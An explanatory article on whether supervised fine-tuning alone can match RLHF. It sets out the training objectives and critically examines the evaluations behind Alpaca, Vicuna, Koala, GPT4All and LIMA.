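# Whether supervised fine-tuning alone can match RLHF: the evidence from Alpaca, Vicuna and later models

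## Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, and what it means for one to match the other

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. In SFT, developers collect example responses and train the model to reproduce them. In RLHF, people compare the model's responses, a second model is trained to predict their choices, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used SFT and then RLHF to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. SFT is much simpler and cheaper than RLHF, so developers have good reason to ask whether it is enough by itself.

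That question arose in early 2023. ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, but it then emerged that only one model in OpenAI's earlier instruct series, Davinci003, had gone through reinforcement learning with the usual algorithm. Davinci002 already worked very well without it, which led some to question how much the reinforcement learning mattered, according to Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) in *AlpacaFarm*. In March, two small teams released Alpaca and Vicuna, which were made from Meta's LLaMA by SFT alone and seemed to behave much like OpenAI's assistants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls a popular phrase of the time, "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", and adds that groups working in the open could not afford human preference data, which cost 100,000 to 1 million dollars. Lambert, who has built many RLHF-trained models, thinks the evidence since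 then clearly contradicts the phrase.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Given some text, it produces a likely continuation. Lambert illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base and the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, scraps of dated news and a note on the calendar for 2009. Unlike that output, the response from Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, reads as an answer. It names Bush, gives his dates in office and ends there.

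A direct request can go further astray, because questions on the web often appear in lists of other questions. Fortune (2022) reported that someone who asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get similar phrases in return. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives two more examples. GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog with three more requests for stories, and to a question about a few lines of code with four multiple-choice options. The prompts were hand-picked, but the outputs were not, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

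So the problem is partly reliability. A user could get GPT-3 to answer by putting a few worked examples before the request, and tuning makes answering the default. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said that its procedure, which included RLHF, "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The reason it gave was that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

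The effect of SFT is harder to isolate with newer base models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models 500 mathematics questions without a template, the fixed wording that marks a text as a dialogue. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". They guess that Qwen's developers put question-and-answer pairs into the pretraining text. If so, an experiment that starts from a Qwen2.5 base model has in effect used some SFT, even if it is described as using none.

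### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the training task of pretraining, predicting the next token, and changes the text. Each example is a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, and training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the response:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to a token given the prompt and the earlier part of the response. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections come from the tokens the model was least likely to write.

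The sum runs over the response tokens only. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models on a dozen public SFT datasets and masked every prompt token, so that the models learned to write the assistant's turns and not the user's. They also closed each response with an end marker. A model that has learned to produce this marker stops when its answer is finished, unlike the Llama base model above. Developers keep the updates small by using a learning rate that, according to Lambert, is usually ten to a hundred times smaller in SFT than in pretraining.

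The responses come from three sources. People can write them, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, whose SFT set had about 13,000 prompts. Developers can also select existing question-and-answer pairs from forums and how-to sites, in which case most of the labour goes into choosing which to keep. The third source is another model, usually a stronger one, and its responses are called distilled data. The model that writes the responses is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. Alpaca's 52,002 examples came from Davinci003. Vicuna's came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared, so people wrote the prompts and models wrote the replies.

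The source of the training responses shapes the style the student model learns. In the datasets that Wang and colleagues compared, the average ShareGPT response is more than eleven times as long as the average response in Flan V2, a collection assembled from existing language-processing tasks and human-written instructions. Practice has also changed since 2023. Lambert notes that human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, but large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks, and about a million prompts make a good foundation for later training stages.

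### RLHF, step by step

RLHF starts from an SFT model because a raw base model would seldom produce two serious attempts at an answer, so people could learn little from comparing its outputs. In Ouyang and colleagues' procedure, contractors first wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

The second step collects preference data. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, mostly from the SFT model. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one sitting gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Those pairs train a reward model, a language model whose final layer OpenAI replaced with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a response. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

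$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a lead of one point, the higher-scored response is preferred 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points, 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training raises the probability of the choices that people made by lowering $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ for each pair, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A probabilistic formula suits the data because OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

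In the third step the developers train the SFT model against the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The penalty uses the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the new model gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.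 Without the penalty, training would drift towards text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, and the model could collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

Responses are strings of discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. They instead use a reinforcement learning algorithm, which in most early work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO estimates for each token how much better or worse the result was than expected. PPO then makes tokens that led to better results more likely and the others less likely. It clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to change them by a large amount in a single step. The cycle repeats with fresh responses.

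Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It treats $s_\theta(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ as the reward of a response $y$ and puts that into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

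Each step therefore makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

Best-of-$n$ sampling uses more computation for each answer instead of training the assistant further. The SFT model generates $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Dubois and colleagues used $n = 1024$, so every answer required generating and scoring 1,024 responses.

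A method can use the ordinary SFT loss and still not count as "SFT alone". In expert iteration, a developer runs best-of-$n$, keeps the winners and fine-tunes on them with that loss. Dubois and colleagues rightly include this among the methods that learn from feedback, because human comparisons decided which responses went into the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose that a child asks why the moon changes shape, and that an SFT model has only three possible replies. Reply A is evasive, B is correct but technical, and C is correct and simple. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. For the objective above the best possible model has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues give as

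$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, each starting probability is multiplied by $e$ to the power of its reward, and the results are divided by their sum, 2.79.

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | KL-regularised optimum | Limit of SFT on C |
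|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, evasive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |
| B, correct but technical | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0 |
| C, correct and simple | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 1 |

The optimum still gives some probability to replies other than the best one. Always giving C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 from leaving the model alone. The optimum has a reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net of 1.03. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.5 halves the penalty for any given change to the model and raises the probability of C to 0.80. The penalty also protects against a bad reward model, but only weakly. If the reward model had mistakenly scored the evasive reply at 3, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ would give that reply a probability of 0.81.

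In SFT on a single chosen reply, if a writer supplies C, the loss on this prompt starts at $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$ and falls to zero as C's probability goes to one, though real training stops well short of that limit. Nothing in the example records that B is better than A. If the writer supplies B, SFT pushes the model towards B just as hard, even though the model could already produce something better. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write SFT as the special case of reinforcement learning in which the recorded response earns a reward of one divided by its current probability (here 5 for C) and every other response earns nothing.

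SFT can reach the RLHF optimum if its training data has the right distribution. Suppose the training set holds a great many replies to the child's question, of which 18% are A, 29% are B and 53% are C. The model that minimises the SFT loss on that set gives the replies exactly those probabilities. SFT copies the distribution in its data, whatever process produced it, and a teacher model trained with RLHF produces data of this kind. But SFT has no way of its own to find out that C is better than B, so that information has to come from the examples.

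### Four senses of "match"

An SFT model can match an RLHF model in one respect and fall far behind in another. Much of the argument since 2023 has come from people who meant different things by "match".

In the least demanding sense, a supervised fine-tuned model matches an RLHF model if it answers in the same manner. It treats a question as something to answer, replies in the tone and layout of an assistant, and stops when it has finished. A reader can check this by looking at a handful of outputs.

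A second sense is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers the model's response to a reference model's. Dubois and colleagues measured win rates against Davinci003 on 805 instructions, with language models as simulated judges. A win rate of 50% means parity with the reference model on those prompts, according to that judge. Changing the reference model, the prompts or the judge can change the win rate.

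Measured ability means scores on tasks with a known right answer, such as exam questions, school mathematics or programs that must run. Models with similar measured ability can have very different win rates. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. The model trained on Flan V2 scored 50.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and the model trained on ShareGPT scored 49.3%. Yet when GPT-4 judged them against Davinci003, the Flan model won 3.2% of comparisons and the ShareGPT model won 70.5%. In school mathematics, a model trained on worked reasoning steps got 40.0% of answers correct and the ShareGPT model got 27.0%, although the first model's win rate was only 6.0%.

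Reliability on unusual or harmful prompts is the hardest sense to test, since ordinary prompt sets contain few of them. These prompts include questions with a false premise, instructions with several constraints at once, requests that an assistant ought to refuse, and attempts to talk it out of refusing. RLHF does not guarantee reliability on such prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, and when Ouyang and colleagues explicitly prompted it for toxic text, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did. InstructGPT therefore sets a rather low standard for an SFT model to match in this sense.

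In all four senses, the answer also depends on which RLHF model the SFT model is compared with. Some comparisons tune the same base model with and without preference data, which isolates the effect of the method. Others compare an SFT model with a company's finished product, so the base model, the data and the amount of work differ too. The claims of early 2023 were mostly based on this second kind of comparison. The base model alone can make a large difference. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same SFT data. The models' average scores over six tests, five of ability and one win rate, ranged from 22.2 for Meta's older OPT to 45.7 for LLaMA-2.

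## The view that cheap imitation comes close to ChatGPT

The most optimistic reading of Alpaca and Vicuna was that a few hundred dollars of SFT could reproduce most of what made ChatGPT useful. A developer needed a good base model, which Meta had just supplied, and a large set of answers from an existing assistant. A model trained by SFT on a proprietary assistant's outputs is called an imitation model. On this view, its developers need no preference data of their own, because the answers the model copies already reflect whatever RLHF did for the assistant. Most of the early evidence came from two blog posts, with Alpaca's reporting a tie with Davinci003 and Vicuna's reporting 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

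### Alpaca

Stanford researchers built Alpaca because academics had no model of this kind that they could examine in detail. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues write that a strong base model and good instruction data were hard to get on a university budget. They used LLaMA as the base model and adapted self-instruct, in which a language model writes new training examples after seeing a few human ones, to produce the data.

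Alpaca's developers started from 175 human-written instructions with answers. They put examples from this set into prompts for Davinci003, which wrote similar instructions and then answered them. This produced 52,000 different examples, about 300 for each human-written one, and cost less than $500 in OpenAI fees. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA then took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre chips and cost less than $100.

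The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and Davinci003 without knowing which model had written each one. The prompts came from the self-instruct test set, which covers everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and Davinci003 won 89, which surprised the team.

Ninety wins out of 179 is a win rate of 50.3%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 179}$, or 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 58%. The result is consistent with a tie, but also with people preferring Davinci003 in 57 out of 100 cases. Narrowing the margin to three points either way would have taken nearly 1,100 comparisons. According to Dubois and colleagues, the self-instruct test set has 252 prompts, and Taori and colleagues don't account for the other 73. If those were ties, the two models were even more alike on this test than the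 interval suggests.

The choice of prompts matters more than the sample size. Each prompt was a single request with no follow-up questions. Vicuna's developers pointed out that good chatbots can answer the self-instruct prompts so well that people struggle to see differences between them. A near tie on such easy prompts is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally good in general.

Alpaca soon did worse than Davinci003 in a larger test. Dubois and colleagues, who included all eight of Alpaca's creators, had crowdworkers compare the two models on 805 instructions. Alpaca won 40.7% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 44%. On *AlpacaEval*, an automatic leaderboard with GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate was only 26.5%.

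But the crowdworkers also provided the best evidence for Alpaca. They preferred the untuned LLaMA 7B to Davinci003 only 6.5% of the time, but preferred Alpaca 40.7% of the time. Spending about $600 on data and computing therefore closed most of the gap between the base model and Davinci003. It also took Alpaca past Davinci001, an older OpenAI model built to follow instructions, which the crowdworkers preferred to Davinci003 32.5% of the time.

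### Vicuna

Vicuna followed on 30 March 2023. Its developers, working as LMSYS, were students and academics at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, converted the web pages back into plain formatted text, and removed some inappropriate or low-quality samples. They also cut long conversations into pieces that fit the model's context, the text it can process at once.

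LMSYS used Alpaca's training code with two main changes. They computed the loss on only the chatbot's turns, across a whole conversation, so the model could learn to answer a follow-up using what came before. They also raised the maximum context from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Alpaca's limit would have cut off many conversations after a reply or two. LMSYS put their dataset at 40 times the size of Alpaca's, presumably counting text and not examples, since they had 70,000 conversations and Alpaca had 52,000 examples.

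Training on longer text cost more, so the team saved money by renting spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When that happened, their software moved the job to another location and resumed it. This cut the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model from around $1,000 to $300. Training took a day on eight A100s.

These prices leave out most of what went into the models. LMSYS's comparison lists 135,000 GPU-hours for pretraining LLaMA-13B, about 700 times the 192 GPU-hours that eight chips supply in a day. The $300 also includes nothing for data, which ChatGPT's users had already produced, and neither team's budget includes what OpenAI spent on the teacher model. Nobody had made a ChatGPT from scratch for $300, but this doesn't refute the view, which concerns what a small team must add once a base model and an assistant exist.

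### What the 90% measured

LMSYS announced that Vicuna had "more than 90%" of the quality of ChatGPT and of Bard, Google's chatbot. The figure is the ratio of Vicuna's total score to the other chatbot's. GPT-4 wrote 80 questions in eight categories, including roleplay, coding and mathematics, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of some quantity). For each question, LMSYS put the answers of two chatbots into one prompt, and GPT-4 rated both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS then added up each chatbot's ratings, for a total out of 800 in each pairing.

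| Vicuna-13B's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna as a percentage of opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

Vicuna's total score of 638 was 92% of ChatGPT's 693, an average of 8.0 per question against 8.7. Yet GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as better than or equal to ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions. Both figures can be right because a ratio of totals doesn't measure how often each chatbot wins. A chatbot that scored 8 on every question against an opponent's 9 would have 89% of the opponent's total without winning a single question.

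Vicuna's 92% is much less impressive than it sounds, because its untuned base model also scored high. LLaMA-13B got 74% of Vicuna's total, even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. If these percentages measured quality, LLaMA would have 68% of ChatGPT's quality (74% of 92%) before anyone had trained it to answer a question.

A ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as weight. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the scale's zero is a convention, and GPT-4's ratings have the same defect. If a score of 5 marked a useless answer and only the points above 5 counted, each chatbot would lose 400 points. The gap between them would stay at 55, but the totals would fall to 238 for Vicuna and 293 for ChatGPT. Vicuna would then have 81% of ChatGPT's score, with no change in either chatbot's answers.

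The natural baseline for a claim about fine-tuning is the model before fine-tuning. Vicuna led LLaMA by 181 points and trailed ChatGPT by 55, which would put it about 77% of the way from the base model to ChatGPT. Even this figure is unreliable, because it adds gaps from two separate pairings, and the totals depend on the pairing. GPT-4 gave the same Vicuna answers 704 points when they were paired with Alpaca's and 638 when they were paired with ChatGPT's. That 66-point difference is larger than the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. When paired with LLaMA's answers, Vicuna's earned 694, one point more than ChatGPT's earned when paired with Vicuna's. GPT-4 was evidently rating each answer partly by comparison with the other one in the prompt.

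Other researchers who reused the 80 questions had the same problem. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning with little memory, reports wide margins of error and suggests they arise because "it is unclear what 8 on a 10 point scale means". The order of the answers also affected the results. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT was 51.3% when Vicuna's answer came first and 23.8% when it came second.

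Vicuna's score relative to ChatGPT's fell on MT-Bench, a test LMSYS introduced in June 2023 with 80 harder questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 was again the judge, but it rated one chatbot at a time. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gives averages of 7.94 for GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI's model behind ChatGPT), 6.39 for Vicuna-13B and 2.61 for LLaMA-13B. Vicuna's share of ChatGPT's score was now 80%, and LLaMA's share of Vicuna's had dropped from 74% to 41%. Vicuna had probably not got worse, since LMSYS had by then released newer versions trained on more conversations. It lagged most in extracting information from a text, coding and mathematics. Its average also dropped more on the follow-up questions, from 6.81 to 5.96, compared with 8.08 to 7.81 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

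### Which chatbot people preferred

Votes by ordinary users avoid the problem of the scale. LMSYS ran a website, Chatbot Arena, where visitors asked whatever they liked, saw answers from two unnamed chatbots and picked the better one. LMSYS turned the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), based on 13,000 votes from late April and early May, rates GPT-3.5-turbo at 1155, Vicuna-13B at 1083, Alpaca-13B at 904 and LLaMA-13B at 826. These ratings predict that Vicuna would beat GPT-3.5-turbo about 40% of the time and that Alpaca would beat it about 19% of the time. LMSYS described a "substantial gap" between the proprietary and open models.

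Even so, a 40% chance against the market leader is remarkable for a model trained for $300. In the same votes, leaving ties aside, GPT-4 won 82% of its matches against Vicuna and 79% against GPT-3.5-turbo, so Vicuna did almost as well against the best chatbot on the site as OpenAI's previous model did. LMSYS also observed that many users' questions were easy and needed little reasoning or knowledge, and that Vicuna could match GPT-4 on these. Someone who mostly asked such questions would have had little reason to pay for GPT-4.

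One human evaluation even put Vicuna ahead of ChatGPT. In *QLoRA*, crowdworkers compared several chatbots' answers to Vicuna's 80 questions, giving Vicuna an Elo rating of 984 and ChatGPT 916, which implies a win rate of about 60% for Vicuna. The order reversed when GPT-4 judged answers to 953 queries from Open Assistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations, with ChatGPT at 1015 and Vicuna at 936. Both the judge and the questions had changed, but GPT-4 also put Vicuna slightly ahead on the original 80 questions, at 974 to 966. *QLoRA* therefore describes Vicuna's question set as favouring open models.

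The evidence for this view is strongest when imitation models are compared with an older RLHF model. On *AlpacaEval*, with GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna-13B had a 70.4% win rate against Davinci003. So if "match" means a win rate of at least 50% against a model trained with RLHF, SFT had already matched RLHF in the spring of 2023. However, ChatGPT's win rate against Davinci003 was 86.1%, and Vicuna was trained on answers from ChatGPT, which was itself trained with RLHF.

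### What the two teams warned about

Both teams qualified their headline claims. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. They described hallucination, or confidently stating false information, as a common failure of Alpaca, even compared with Davinci003. In one example, the model named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it ceased to be in 1974. In another, it produced well-written misinformation. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models and partly because they had not designed adequate safety measures.

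The team shut down the public demo soon after launch, on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The team had not trained Alpaca to refuse harmful requests, so the demo relied on a separate OpenAI tool to catch harmful content.

LMSYS put an asterisk on the 90% in their headline, pointing to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". They wrote that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, that its statements might be inaccurate, and that they had not done enough to make it safe. They also found that GPT-4 was a weak judge of answers about coding and mathematics, so the score was least trustworthy in the areas where they thought Vicuna was weakest.

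With these caveats, the posts are evidence only that SFT models can answer like an assistant and win a good share of comparisons on ordinary prompts. Neither team reported exam scores or tests of harmful requests at launch, so the posts could not show parity in measured ability or reliability.

### How people received the results in 2023

Many readers paid more attention to the prices than to the caveats. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, published on the day of Alpaca's release, Willison (2023) described the model as part of a "Stable Diffusion moment" for language models. Hobbyists had quickly built on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and modify. The same seemed to be happening with LLaMA, which within days people had got running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer.

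A later imitation model, GPT4All, came from the company Nomic, which collected about a million prompts with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo in a single week of March. Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues report in *GPT4All* that they discarded malformed and repetitive examples, kept 437,605, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on them with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The project cost $800 in computing, including failed attempts, and $500 in fees to OpenAI. GPT4All adds little to the case for parity because its developers did not compare its answers with ChatGPT's. They compared it only with a version of Alpaca, and they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to the reference answers.

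Koala, a dialogue model from Berkeley released in early April, had a more relevant test because its developers asked people to compare it with ChatGPT. According to a Google researcher's memo, Koala cost about $100 to train, and users preferred it or had no preference more than half the time. This counts every tie in Koala's favor, and even the memo's author gave ChatGPT a slight edge. In the Chatbot Arena ratings of early May, Koala was 133 points below GPT-3.5-turbo, which implies a win rate of about 32% against that model.

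*Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), a leaked Google memo published by the newsletter SemiAnalysis, became the best-known statement of the optimistic view. A "moat" is a lasting advantage over competitors. The memo argued that open developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Fine-tuning was so cheap that many people could build on each other's improvements to the same model, while a company that retrained a giant model from scratch would lose those improvements. The memo described the best open models as already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and argued that customers would not pay for a restricted product if a free one was about as good.

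The memo's claim of near-equality depended on chatbot evaluations, though its argument about speed did not, and its author doubted part of this evidence. The memo calls Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect", but also calls the model materially better than its predecessors. It lists Koala's result under a heading that says real people could not tell the difference from ChatGPT. A study of preferences cannot show that, because a person may see a clear difference between two answers and like both equally. Patel and Ahmad stressed that the memo was one employee's opinion, and they disagreed with it.

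Others readily repeated the 90% figure. *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, a press release from MBZUAI, one of the universities involved, stated that Vicuna's responses reached 90% of ChatGPT's subjective quality. It concluded that the research "undermines that orthodoxy", meaning the view that better results require more parameters. A ratio of GPT-4's ratings on 80 questions cannot support that conclusion, and LMSYS's own later results contradict it. Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose with its size, from 6.00 at 7 billion parameters to 6.39 at 13 billion and 7.12 at 33 billion.

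*Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, published in the newsletter Interconnects in reply to the memo, accepted that a model by itself gives a company no lasting advantage, but argued that a large base of regular users does, through their habits and the data they supply. In particular, open projects would struggle to get good and varied prompts for fine-tuning. Vicuna supports this point, since its developers had 70,000 realistic conversations to train on only because people had used ChatGPT and then chosen to publish the results.

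## The view that a small set of good examples is enough because pretraining does the work

Alpaca and Vicuna each learned from tens of thousands of answers written by OpenAI's models. In May 2023, researchers at Meta and three universities reported that 1,000 examples could be enough, and that none had to come from a chatbot. They argued that a base model learns nearly everything an assistant needs during pretraining, so tuning only has to show it how to present an answer. If they are right, developers should focus on choosing good examples rather than collecting more, and RLHF may add little.

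### What went into LIMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 750,000 tokens, using the ordinary SFT loss. They named the resulting model LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment".

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer sites), science and technology | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 |
| wikiHow (how-to articles) | 200 |
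| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum (short fiction) | 150 |
| Written by the authors | 200 |
| Super-Natural Instructions (existing language tasks) | 50 |

LIMA took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. It dropped answers that were very short or very long, that used "I" or "my", or that referred to other answers. The researchers picked the Reddit stories by hand because popular replies there are often jokes. They kept to one tone in the answers they wrote themselves, usually acknowledging the question before answering it.

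LIMA is a better test of SFT alone than Vicuna because people wrote its examples, whereas Vicuna was trained on responses from an RLHF-trained model. Human preferences still had some influence on LIMA's training data, since Stack Exchange users had voted for 400 of the answers. But LIMA was not trained on human comparisons of its own outputs, as it would have been in RLHF.

LIMA did use the model's outputs to decide when to stop training. Perplexity on held-out text, the usual guide, was misleading because it got worse while the answers got better. The researchers instead read answers to 50 held-out prompts and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth pass through the data.

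### How LIMA did against RLHF models

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts, 230 written by a second group of authors and 70 taken from Reddit. For each pair, they could say that one answer was significantly better or that neither was. Zhou and colleagues report how often LIMA's answer was equal or preferred.

| Opponent | LIMA equal or preferred | Opponent preferred |
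|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic's assistant) | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| Davinci003 | 65% | 35% |

As in Koala's test, "equal or preferred" makes the weaker model look better by counting every tie in its favor. If crowdworkers saw no significant difference in a quarter of cases, two copies of the same model would each win 37.5% of the time and tie 25% of the time. Parity would then be 62.5%, not 50%, so LIMA's 58% against Bard would be a loss. Its 43% against GPT-4 would consist of 18% wins and 25% ties, and GPT-4 would be equal or preferred in 82% of cases.

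LIMA won more comparisons against Davinci003 than it lost. This is the most important result for whether SFT can match RLHF, because Davinci003 was trained with RLHF and LIMA did not learn from an RLHF model. With 300 prompts, each percentage in the table has a margin of error of plus or minus five or six points.

But the two models had different base models, and LLaMA 65B may have been the better starting point. Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to the same LLaMA, so we don't know what it would have added. They did hold the base model fixed when they compared LIMA with a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, which they trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA. That is good evidence for choosing examples carefully, but neither model had gone through RLHF.

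The test prompts may also have suited LIMA. The authors who wrote the training prompts had been in contact with those who wrote the test prompts, and the paper acknowledges that this led to some shared assumptions. In a sample of 50 test prompts, 43 had a training example with a related format. LIMA met the requirements of 44 of the 50, and the authors rated half of its answers excellent. They then gathered 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set. LIMA failed on four of these, so it was not just repeating familiar formats.

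Zhou and colleagues admit that LIMA is less robust than commercial products. An unlucky sample during generation or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer. Testing one answer per prompt, with mostly ordinary prompts, would reveal little of this weakness. LIMA may therefore be less reliable than Davinci003 despite matching its win rate.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to learn which properties of the data mattered. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 6.

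To test diversity, LIMA compared 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where people ask all sorts of questions, with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every title is a "how to". The model trained on Stack Exchange did significantly better, though LIMA notes that the two sites differ in other ways too, so diversity may not be the whole explanation. To test quality, LIMA compared filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and filtering raised the grade by half a point. To test quantity, LIMA repeatedly doubled the number of filtered examples, up to 16 times the original number, but the grades did not improve.

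The experiment on quantity shows only that more data of the same kind did not help on a test that rewarded layout. The extra data came from one site. ChatGPT graded the answers, and its instructions reserved the top grade for those that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists to make the information easier to read. A model can learn to write lists from a few examples, and further examples cannot then raise that part of the grade.

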